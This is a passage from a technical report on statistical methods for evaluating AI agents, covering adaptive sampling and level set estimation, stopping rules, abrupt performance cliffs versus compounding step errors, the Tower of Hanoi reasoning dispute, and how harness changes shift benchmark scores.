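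Noise also made their problems hard. At a threshold of 75%, a single pass/fail result has a standard deviation of 0.43, while success in their perception tasks ranged only from 50%, for guessing, to 100%. An agent's success rate can often fall to zero, and this wider range may make the boundary somewhat easier to find.

Owen and colleagues had earlier tested the effect of concentrating on the threshold by simulating 150 trials on each of 26 two-factor problems, mostly based on hearing tests. In some cases, a rule that targeted the threshold needed fewer than 50 trials to become as accurate as a rule for learning the whole surface was after 150. But it often gave worse estimates of the success rate away from the threshold. An evaluator who wants to know both where an agent becomes unreliable and how badly it does beyond that point needs some runs for each purpose.

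### Tests of underwater vehicles and cars

Engineers have used similar loops to test autonomous vehicles in simulation. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) from Johns Hopkins University. RAPT looks for places where nearby results are likely to differ and few previous runs lie close by. According to the dissertation *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, naval testing facilities use it, and engineers have checked the resulting field tests on a real vehicle.

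Earlier work on RAPT assumed that a scenario always has the same outcome. To see how navigation errors and currents affect the outcome, Mullins and colleagues generated 40,000 scenarios that varied five factors: the start time, and the latitude and longitude of an obstacle and of a no-go area. They ran each scenario ten times. In one scenario, the vehicle completed its mission safely on one run, stayed safe but did not complete the mission on another, and completed the mission but broke a safety rule on a third.

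Mullins and colleagues used these 400,000 runs to build artificial one- and two-factor problems with similar noise, then compared RAPT's adaptive method with a Sobol sequence on those problems, not on the runs themselves. They varied the width of the zone where the outcome was uncertain. The adaptive method located the boundary more tightly when the zone was narrow, but its advantage shrank as the zone widened. A run counted as a hit if it was within 0.01 of the boundary. When the zone's standard deviation reached 0.35 on the same scale, the adaptive method spread its runs as evenly as the Sobol sequence. An evaluator should therefore expect little benefit from adaptive sampling if an agent's success declines slowly across the whole tested range.

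Graded measures were more robust to noise than pass/fail results. As navigation errors grew, the pass/fail boundary became less distinct until it separated successes from failures no better than chance, but the boundaries based on distance to a waypoint and distance to the recovery point stayed in place.

Locating a boundary can take many runs when they are all chosen in advance. Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, simulated a car approaching a traffic jam and varied the car's speed, the speed of the last vehicle in the jam and the width of the radar's view. They used a Gaussian process classifier to estimate the boundary from a random sample and again from a Latin hypercube. With 100 runs in each sample, the two boundaries were up to 4.5 units apart, in a distance that combines kilometres per hour and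 degrees. With 1,000 runs in each, they were still up to 1.25 units apart. The simulation left out sensor errors, so the disagreement probably came from where the runs happened to fall.

Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did place runs adaptively. Their method, GUARD, divides the space into settings where the car passes, settings where it fails, and settings that are still unknown. They tested a motion planner in ten driving scenarios with five factors each. The car failed if it came within one metre of a collision. GUARD spent its first 200 tests wherever the metamodel was most uncertain and the next 800 according to the straddle rule. The table compares it with three other methods that had the same budget:

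| Method | Space labelled pass or fail | Failing settings correctly labelled | Share of "pass" labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |
| Coarse grid | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Covering array for pairs | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| Level set estimation on a coarse grid | 72.8% | 14.8% | 16.0% |

The last row shows that adaptive sampling isn't enough on its own. The method in that row assumes that all settings within a grid box have the same outcome, and with five factors the boxes have to be large.

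The straddle rule worked well here, although it failed on Letham and colleagues' six- and eight-factor problems. One likely reason is that GUARD's metamodel used the distance to a collision in metres, which contains much more information than a pass or a fail. If an agent evaluation's pass/fail rule is a cut-off on a graded score, the evaluator can likewise use the score itself in the metamodel.

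### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop when the budget runs out. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) search for prompts on which a language model passes about half the time. They also stop if a set number of consecutive rounds find no new prompt of this kind.

A more direct rule for a boundary is to stop when its location is known precisely enough for the decision. With one factor, the evaluator could stop when the 95% interval for the threshold is no more than five steps wide, and with several, when less than 5% of the space remains unknown. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) provides a formal rule of this type. It is meant to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any misclassified setting has a value within ε of the required level. All these rules rely on the metamodel's estimate of its uncertainty,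 so a metamodel that underestimates it will end the experiment too soon.

An evaluator who instead stops as soon as the agent appears to meet p∗ will approve too many agents. If a standard test has a 5% chance of a false positive, performing it up to ten times at equal intervals and stopping at the first positive result raises that chance to about 19%. *E-values*, which are running measures of the evidence against a hypothesis, avoid this problem. If the hypothesis is true, an e-value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the analyst checks it. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) uses sequential e-values to assess the quality of agents, including a coding agent, with guarantees that hold even when the results determine when to stop.

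Evaluators rarely run agent episodes one at a time, because 100 can run at once. They can choose a batch of settings before each update, but the settings should be some distance apart, since the 100 highest-ranked ones would probably be almost identical.

### What adaptive sampling can miss or distort

An adaptive search may map one boundary accurately and never visit another region where the agent fails. Even GUARD correctly labelled only 59% of the failing settings, and its average results imply that it labelled about a quarter as "pass" and left the rest unknown.

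*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) reports a related trade-off from more than a million tests of applications such as in-car navigation. In nearly all cases, guided searches found many more failures than random or combinatorial searches. A guided search that also rewarded variety found more types of failure than the other guided searches, but fewer failures in total.

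The usual protection is to reserve part of the budget for runs spread over the whole space. Suppose an agent always fails in a region that takes up 1/64 of the space. With 100 random episodes, there is a 21% chance that none falls in the region, and reducing that chance to 5% takes 191 episodes. Even if an episode does fall there, a single failure might look like bad luck, so the evaluator should run more episodes around any unexpected failure.

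Adaptive runs also give a misleading average. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time in an easy region covering 80% of the space, 50% of the time in a boundary zone covering 10%, and 10% of the time in a hard region covering the remaining 10%. Its average success rate over the whole space is 78%. If the evaluator runs 70% of the episodes in the boundary zone, 20% in the easy region and 10% in the hard region, the agent succeeds in only 54% of them, because most of the episodes come from the boundary zone. To estimate the average, the evaluator can use only the evenly spread runs, or average the metamodel's predictions over the mix of conditions that users will meet.

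*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach when testing models on prompts. It uses one rule to choose prompts for estimating average performance and another to find failures. The rule for the average picks the prompt that most reduces the variance of the estimate, which includes predictions for untested prompts. The estimate came within one percentage point of the true average with 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods. The proof that it is unbiased assumes that the new model's scores follow the same statistical pattern as those of earlier models, so the estimate could be biased for an unusual model.

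Finally, the metamodel's assumptions determine where the runs go. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025), which uses a Gaussian process to choose which abilities to test, explicitly assumes that a model's performance varies smoothly from one ability to the next. Owen and colleagues set up their metamodel so that the score was very unlikely to vary over distances shorter than a tenth of a factor's range, because human perception rarely varies over such short distances. With the same setting, someone evaluating an agent could see successes on both sides of a narrow band of failures, conclude that the agent also succeeds in between, and never test there.

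A wrong assumption does more harm in an adaptive experiment than in a fixed one. One of the metamodels that Owen and colleagues tested assumed that the second factor shifts the success curve without changing its slope. In a run where this was false, the metamodel's estimated uncertainty about the interior fell so low that all the adaptive trials went to the edges, and it found no threshold. Refitting the data with a better metamodel would not have helped much, because there were almost no results from the interior. With a fixed design, the evaluator would have had interior results to refit.

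### Use on language-model agents

Nobody appears to have published a study that uses level set estimation to map where a language-model agent fails as its environment varies. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close, but they look for failures instead of mapping them, test prompts without an environment, or study other kinds of agent.

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) reports the strongest result on language-model agents. It used 824 recorded trials of 70 airline customer-service scenarios from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that talk to users and operate tools. Its method favours scenarios that the agent seems likely to fail and where failure would do serious harm, such as an irreversible payment. With 50 trials, the method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a search with perfect knowledge could have found, compared with 25% when the trials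 were spread evenly. However, a method that favours failures will keep running scenarios that the agent almost always fails, and those runs do little to locate the boundary.

Wang and colleagues look for a boundary, but they test language models on single prompts and conversations. They start with a plain request and add complications, such as a length limit or a persuasive objection. The search shifts towards more complications when the model passes easily and towards fewer when it fails, much like a staircase procedure. Because the complications come from a list and have no natural order, the search produces a collection of borderline prompts, not a curve that an evaluator could use to predict success under new conditions.

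Adaptive sampling doesn't always save runs. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) compared it with cycling through all the prompts in order. The adaptive methods were more accurate on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, but had no significant advantage on another benchmark.

Work on other agents is closer in design. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a metamodel to search for environments where reinforcement-learning agents fail. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) varies features of a robot's task and maps the robot's performance over all of them, using at least 20–40% fewer trials than random testing. This saving is much smaller than the best in simulation, but each trial avoided saves time on a physical robot.

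An evaluator could test whether level set estimation would help with a language-model agent by replaying recorded results, as Maji and Ghose Chowdhury did. The evaluator would first run a full grid over two or three factors, with many episodes per cell. Each selection rule could then be applied to the recorded episodes, without running new ones, to count how many episodes it needs to recover the boundary. An evenly spread sample from the same records would be the baseline.

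## When performance breaks abruptly or does not fall steadily

Fractional designs, quadratic surfaces and adaptive searches all work best when success declines fairly steadily as conditions get harder. Some agents do well until several difficulties occur together, then fail almost every time. Others do worst in the middle of a range. An evaluator using these methods can misread both patterns, and even a clearly measured drop can have more than one cause.

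### A cliff in a 16-cell grid

Song and Cai compare agents to water, which looks the same as it warms and then suddenly boils. Their grid crosses facts to track with conditions that actions depend on. Each cell has 100 episodes, drawn from ten types of task with ten variants each, and every episode has a limit of 40 steps. At each step the agent calls a language model once to choose an action, once to update a written record of the world, and once to check the action without being able to change it. The simulator tracks the true state, so Song and Cai can compare it with the agent's record throughout.

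A drop between neighbouring settings counts as a cliff only if a statistical test at the 1% level shows that the true success rate fell by more than 30 percentage points. With 100 episodes at each setting, the observed drop must be about 45 points or more to pass. The main cliffs still passed after corrections for multiple tests.

The boundary had yet another shape in a third environment, where each tool call needs the results of earlier ones. The agent failed sooner there than in the object-moving puzzle or the navigation task, and extra dependence lowered success even with only five facts. A second model, GPT-4o mini, succeeded over a larger area but still had a region of complete failure.

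A finer scan at the lowest level of dependence found a threshold of 14.04 facts for Claude Haiku 4.5. The same procedure gave 18.94 for GPT-4o mini, 15.56 for GPT-4o and 9.8 for Llama 3 70B. Song and Cai conclude that stronger models reach the threshold later, but these numbers don't support that well, since GPT-4o mini had a higher threshold than the larger GPT-4o, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest of the four, came third. The estimates have no confidence intervals, so some of the differences may be noise. None of the four models is current, and their thresholds are weak evidence about newer ones.

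Song and Cai also chose the puzzle for their main experiment partly because it showed a steep, steady decline in a pilot. They required success to fall steadily as dependence grew in both models tested, with a drop of at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring levels in each. Only the puzzle met these criteria. The pilot ran ten episodes per level, so a 20-point drop is a difference of two episodes, and chance could have influenced the choice. The selection did not create the cliff, which also appeared in the main grid's 1,600 new episodes. But because Song and Cai selected for steepness, their study can't show how common cliffs are.

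The number of facts doubles from each level to the next, so a steady decline from 10 to 20 facts could pass the same test as a sudden break at 14.

### Small errors that compound

Song and Cai expect a gradual build-up of errors to produce a gradual decline, and they treat the steep drop as evidence of something else: a limit on how much of the world the agent can track. But small errors can also produce a steep drop. If a task has N steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently, it completes the task with probability p^N. Over 40 steps:

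| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 67% |
| 98% | 45% |
| 95% | 13% |
| 90% | 1.5% |

Suppose that going from 10 facts to 20 lowers reliability from 99% to 95% per step. This modest drop at each step reduces success on the whole task by 54 points, enough to pass the cliff test.

The formula also applies when the evaluator varies length instead of load. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that at 99% reliability per step, success drops below one half at 69 steps. If reliability stays constant, success declines slowly with length. It falls to 10% at a length log(0.1)/log(0.9), or about 22, times the length at which it is 90%. At 99% reliability, success is 90% at about 10 steps and 10% at about 229. A constant error rate therefore can't explain an agent that succeeds 95% of the time at 20 steps and 5% at 25.

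*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* replaces the constant with a *hazard*, λₜ, the chance of failing at step t after surviving all the earlier ones. The chance of surviving N steps is then

(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N).

Some evidence suggests that errors make further errors more likely. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, with step-by-step labels for the first two fields. In one of those fields, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the other, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. After a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third.

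Task difficulty may explain part of this pattern, since a hard task produces many errors whether or not one error causes the next. However, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites an experiment in which a model's later accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong answers into its history.

When errors cluster, the average error rate is also a poor input for p^N. With the 3.0% and 40.4% figures, an agent would make errors on about 4.8% of steps in the long run. If those errors were independent, 14% of 40-step runs would contain no mistake. The true share would be 0.97^40, or 30%, because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer runs. The evaluator should instead use the rate of first mistakes, which is 3.0% here.

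*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested whether success rates compound with task length, using 396 tasks and ten open models. To predict a model's success rate on tasks about four times as long, the paper raised its rate on short tasks to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B, the predicted rate was 33% and the actual rate was 22%. The paper concludes that performance declines faster than compounding predicts. But by the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better than predicted on the long tasks. The factor of four is also rough, since the short tasks take people up to five minutes and the long ones take between 30 minutes and two hours. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent compounding a useful null model but not a confirmed law.

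Errors can even accumulate smoothly and still produce a sharper drop than p^N does. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, assume that small inaccuracies build up inside the model as it processes more text, and that it gives a wrong answer once their total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

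accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the problem. This table compares the formula with a constant error rate when both give 50% at length 100:

| Length | Constant error rate | Raju and Netrapalli, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

In the last column, accuracy falls from 90% to 10% over a 4.7-fold increase in length instead of a 22-fold one, and larger values of q make the drop even sharper. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, such as arithmetic and list reversal, with three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. Assuming independent errors did not give a good fit to most of the results. The tests used single answers rather than runs by agents with tools.

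The steepness of a curve is therefore weak evidence about its cause. Other measurements separate the two explanations better:

| Measurement | Small errors compound | The agent can track only so much |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps at the same load | The success rate is roughly squared, so 80% becomes 64% | Little change below the limit |
| Error rate per step as the load grows | Rises smoothly | Jumps at the limit |
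| Correct the agent's record halfway through | Later steps are about as reliable as early ones | Errors soon return if the load is above the limit |

Anand and colleagues built an eight-operation workflow in which extra steps can't be the cause of a change in success. They don't claim to have found a universal failure threshold.

Song and Cai's step-by-step measurements support part of their account. Across three environments and two models, they looked at failed episodes near the cliff in which the agent's record became unreliable and the agent also took an invalid action. The record became unreliable first in 71% to 78% of these episodes, typically by two steps, and the invalid action came first in at most 3%. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in the puzzle, agreement between the record and the true state was 84% three steps before the first invalid action, then fell to 68%, 51% and finally 39%. This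 is good evidence that the agent acts on a wrong picture of the world, but not that it hit a limit, because small mistakes in updating the record could accumulate and produce the same order of events. Task length also had a significant effect in their experiments, as it would if mistakes accumulated.

An evaluator can report the threshold without knowing its cause, but the cause matters for predicting performance on longer tasks and choosing a remedy. Frequent checks would help an agent whose errors compound, while an agent at the limit of its memory needs less to remember.

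### The Illusion of Thinking dispute

The same question was behind a public argument about reasoning models in 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by researchers at Apple, tested models on four kinds of puzzle, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, though they had room for more. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

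Much of the argument concerned the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A decline in performance that looks abrupt when plotted against the number of disks therefore looks more gradual when plotted against the number of moves.

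Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. Lawsen pointed out the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles and calculated that a limit of 64,000 tokens, the units of text a model produces, is enough to list the moves for only 12 or 13 disks. Most models failed before nine disks, however, and Lawsen suggested that they were choosing to cut long answers short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models answered correctly in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. The result suggests that the models knew the method, but it doesn't show that they could carry out thousands of moves without error.

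A revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks and responded to the objection that limits on output length caused the failures. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 100 of 1,023. A shortened answer would be incomplete but would not contain an illegal move that early, so output limits can't explain most of these failures.

The researchers also repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token. It still failed, but at eight disks instead of nine. They took this as evidence that sampling long sequences doesn't cause the collapse. The test rules out unlucky random choices as the cause, but a model can still make occasional mistakes if its most likely token is sometimes wrong.

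A constant error rate per move fits part of this result. With ordinary sampling, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves. That implies 99.3% reliability per move, which would give 3% success on the nine-disk puzzles, which take 511 moves. There would then be about a 43% chance that all 25 attempts at nine disks fail, so the fall from 18% to zero can be explained without a higher error rate per move.

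Other results fit a constant error rate less well. Models sometimes made their first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. If every move were equally reliable, the first error would come at about the same point in both. Giving the models the solution algorithm didn't help, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out the steps rather than finding them.

The later paper *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, October 2025) had two models work through the puzzle one move at a time and showed them the new position after each move. The models failed with fewer disks than before, often because they got stuck in loops. If tracking the position had caused the collapse, showing it to them should have delayed the failure. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact sizes at which the models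 failed are unreliable.

A month later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call handled a single move and received only the information it needed. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If a model is right with probability p and has one main wrong alternative, the chance of choosing correctly is

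p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With a 1% error rate per call, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves, and a lead of four gives 99%. The result shows that the collapse is not inevitable when a system corrects errors at every step. It doesn't establish what causes the collapse, because the method also removed the long history that accompanied every move in Su and colleagues' test.

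In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues extended the test to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a threshold, which they define as the point of steepest decline. But even a gradual decline has a steepest point, so almost any falling curve has a threshold by this definition. The researchers expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually and shallow pattern matching to fail abruptly. Yet they also use p^N to explain why accuracy collapses sharply on the Tower of Hanoi, so an abrupt drop can't show whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns.

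### What a cliff does to a factorial design

Whatever causes it, a failure that requires several conditions at once is hard for standard designs to describe. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time unless A, B and C are all high, when it succeeds 20% of the time. In the full design with eight cells, each main effect and interaction compares four cells with the other four. The failing cell is always on the plus side, since its three plus signs multiply to a plus. Every one of the seven effects is therefore

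(90 + 90 + 90 + 20)/4 − 90 = −17.5 points.

No effect stands out, and the three-factor interaction is as large as any main effect, although fractional factorial designs usually assume that such interactions are small. A model with only main effects would predict 55% success for the combination of conditions under which the agent fails.

If the experiment also includes a factor D that has no influence, and uses the half-fraction with D = ABC, then D is high in the failing cell. It therefore also has an apparent effect of −17.5 points and looks as important as A, B and C. In the other half-fraction, with D = −ABC, D is low in the failing cell and appears to raise success by 17.5 points. Running more episodes in the same cells would only make either wrong estimate more precise. Reversing one factor at a time in the failing cell, as with a covering array, would reveal the mistake, because changing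 D would not restore success.

The effects also shrink as the failure requires more conditions. For a drop of 70 points that needs m conditions together, each effect is 70/2^(m−1) points:

| Conditions needed together | Size of each effect | Episodes for an 80% chance of detecting a main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 points | 64 |
| 3 | 17.5 points | 256 |
| 4 | 8.75 points | 1,024 |
| 5 | 4.4 points | 4,096 |

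These are worst-case numbers from the formula used earlier. By contrast, 20 episodes in the cell with every factor at its harder level would produce about four successes instead of 18, however many conditions must combine to cause the failure. If the evaluator knows which levels are harder, this cell belongs in every design, even when the fraction leaves it out.

A quadratic surface has a different problem, because it replaces a step with a slope. Suppose success is 90% up to 30 steps and 20% from 40 steps on. Fitting a quadratic to the log-odds, with equal numbers of episodes at five lengths, gives:

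| Task length | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 90% | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Quadratic fit | 93% | 89% | 74% | 42% | 11% |

The fitted curve puts the 80% threshold at 27 steps, although the agent succeeds 90% of the time at 30. At 40 steps, it predicts twice the agent's actual success rate. If the evaluator had tested only three lengths, 10, 30 and 50 steps, the curve would pass through every result exactly, and the evaluator would see no sign of a bad fit. The curve would then put the 50% threshold at 44 steps, no matter where the break between 30 and 50 was.

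### Success that falls and then recovers

A threshold search usually assumes that success keeps falling once it starts. If an agent succeeded 90% of the time with no irrelevant tools, 40% with 10 and 90% with 20, a two-level experiment comparing 0 with 20 would find no effect. Bisection between those levels would not start, because the agent passes at both.

Khanal and colleagues measured a recovery of this kind. Llama 3.3 70B had these success rates on tasks that take people different amounts of time:

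| Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |

The final rise is 17 points, about 2.5 standard errors. It is the largest rise among ten models, so part of it is probably chance. Another table in the same paper gives 39% and 50% for the last two groups. The average across all the models barely changed, from 50.5% to 52.1%.

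Khanal and colleagues attribute such reversals to the difference between how long a task takes a person and how much work it takes an agent. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes can need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same human length. On a measure that gives partial credit, scores fell only from 0.74 on the shortest document tasks to 0.71 on the longest, but from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks. The recovery therefore doesn't mean that more steps help an agent.

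Distracting text can produce a similar pattern. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on questions whose answers were hidden among irrelevant passages. As the total text doubled repeatedly from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy was 75%, 50.5%, 30.5%, 24%, 38% and 30.5%. The scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 questions per setting. If so, the rise from 24% at 32,000 tokens to 38% at 64,000 is about three standard errors. Accuracy also rose between the same two lengths in most of the other mixtures of passages, so the rise is probably not just noise.

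In the same experiment, accuracy fell sharply as soon as a few distractors were hard to tell from the real answer. With 128,000 tokens of mostly easy distractors, making just 1% of them hard lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 35%. Raising the share from 1% to 80% lowered accuracy by only another 11 points. An evaluator who tested 0%, 40% and 80% would see the drop but would think it happened at a much higher share than it did.

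The kind of distractor can determine whether performance recovers as more distractors are added. *CreativityBench* (2026) asks models to find new uses for objects. Performance fell steadily as dissimilar objects were added, but with similar objects it fell and then partly recovered when there were nine. Averaging over both kinds hides this recovery, so evaluators should make similarity a separate factor.

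Many apparent recoveries in performance are noise. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found accuracies between 7% and 13% over much of a range of misleading passages, and warns against treating the small reversals as real. Each level had 15 attempts, so 7% is one success and 13% is two.

Some problems are hardest at intermediate values of a factor. In 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, the solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. With few conditions, almost any values work, and with many, a contradiction is usually easy to find. The hard cases are in between, and *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) found that language models also did worse there. But *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) found that neither the density of conditions nor the difficulty for a conventional solver reliably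 predicted models' accuracy on the puzzles it tested. Renaming the variables and shuffling the order lowered Llama 3.3's accuracy by 93 points on average, although the logical problem was the same. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a factor that predicts difficulty for a conventional program will also predict it for a model.

### Finding and describing a break

The simplest remedy is to test more levels. Testing five equally spaced lengths from 10 to 50 steps narrows a single break to a 10-step interval, and testing nine narrows it to a 5-step interval. The evaluator can also see a recovery that they would miss with only two levels. But testing three factors at nine levels each takes 729 cells, so this works best for one or two factors that an earlier experiment has picked out.

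Another option is a metamodel that divides the space into regions, as a classification tree does. *Gaussian Process Model for Estimating Piecewise Continuous Regression Functions* (2021) proposes a *jump Gaussian process*, which predicts each point from nearby results on the same side of a cliff, so that the cliff isn't blurred. *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes* (2025) deals with surfaces that have two levels separated by a jump, similar to the success rate of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time under some conditions and 20% under others. *Mind the Jumps* (2025) extends the local approach to more factors by letting a limited number of nearby results have their own offsets, so that they don't distort the prediction.

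These methods predict numerical responses and are usually applied to computer simulations with little or no noise. With only one pass/fail episode per cell, three unlucky failures in a row could look like a jump, so an evaluator would need many episodes per cell or a graded score. Choosing the runs adaptively doesn't remove the need for data. In *Gaussian process emulation for discontinuous response surfaces* (2018), a study of heart simulations, adaptive selection beat random selection, but its progress slowed after about 400 points. By then it was adding points mostly around the boundary, while random selection was still improving predictions elsewhere.

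Measuring errors at each step can reveal a break more directly. Suppose the rate of first errors is 1% per step with 12 facts and 1.3% with 14. If the rate is 1.7% with 16 facts, compounding can account for the fall in overall success, but if it is 20%, something in the agent's behaviour has changed. An experiment with 100 episodes of 40 steps provides up to 4,000 steps for estimating these rates, compared with 100 final outcomes. A simulator can check automatically which steps are wrong, but in realistic tasks someone has to read the record. Language models are not yet dependable enough to replace that reader. The best of the six that Rahman and colleagues tested as judges found the first mistake in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs.

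Once an experiment suggests a break, the evaluator can run a small design on each side of it. For a suspected break at 14 facts, the levels might be 10 and 13 on one side, and 15 and 18 on the other. The smooth curve below uses Raju and Netrapalli's formula with q = 2 and a 50% threshold at 14:

| Number of facts | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth decline | 74% | 55% | 45% | 34% |
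| Break at 14 | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

Crossing each pair of levels with two levels of dependence gives two 2×2 designs. With 50 episodes in each of the eight cells, the evaluator compares 100 episodes at 13 facts with 100 at 15. The standard error of the difference is at most 7 points, which is small enough to distinguish a 10-point drop from a 70-point one. Within each design, main effects and interactions can be interpreted as usual as long as the break falls outside its range. If greater dependence moves the break down to 12 facts, the cell with 13 facts and high dependence will fail while the other three cells in that design succeed. The evaluator then knows which way the boundary shifts as dependence increases and can place the next pair of designs along it.

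## Whether the threshold holds for another setup

An estimated threshold describes one agent configuration in one family of environments, such as the tasks from a single generator. If an agent's success rate drops below 50% at 24 steps, changing the model, harness, tool set, prompt or compute budget could change that number. Song and Cai's thresholds, for example, ranged from about 10 to 19 facts across four models in the same puzzle. Another environment with the same number of steps and the same number of irrelevant tools can also give a different threshold, because those two factors don't fully describe an environment.

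A small change in success moves the threshold a lot where the curve is shallow. For the database agent with visible state, a harness that lowered success by three percentage points at every length would move the 85% threshold from 40 steps to 20.

### Changing the harness

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven benchmarks into one shared harness and ran 15 models for more than 400,000 episodes. It kept each benchmark's tasks and success criteria and compared the results with the scores published for the original harnesses. Some scores rose and others fell. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3% on a set of database tasks, apparently because the original harness had often failed to parse its commands. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 81.1% to 45.6% on customer-service tasks for a shop. On an older version of those customer-service tasks, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0% in the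 original harness but lost by 28.7% to 55.7% in the shared one.

Most of the models in this comparison are old, and the setups differed in more than the harness. The shared setup limited agents to 20 steps, and about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures across the benchmarks came from reaching that limit. The original scores are published figures, so the comparison also can't show how much they would vary in a rerun.

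In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured that variation by running seven newer models in three coding harnesses and repeating many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as a rerun. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could show that eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were at most 5 points in either direction.

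The exceptions depended on the model. The harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, whose responses often hit an output limit that OpenCode did not work around. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led one of those two by 14 points on the hard tasks. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a harness effect measured on one model applies to another. The adapter that connects a harness to a benchmark can matter even more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

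Harness effects may be shrinking as models improve, or they may only look smaller because some tasks have become too easy to show a difference. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores on one set of programming tasks that range from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different harnesses, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another.

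*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. However, these gaps are between averages, in which one model's gain can cancel another's loss.

All these studies compare average scores, not thresholds. After changing the harness, an evaluator can test whether the threshold has moved by running a few cells on each side of the old threshold in both harnesses. Rerunning the old harness shows how much of any difference is noise.

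### Changing the compute budget

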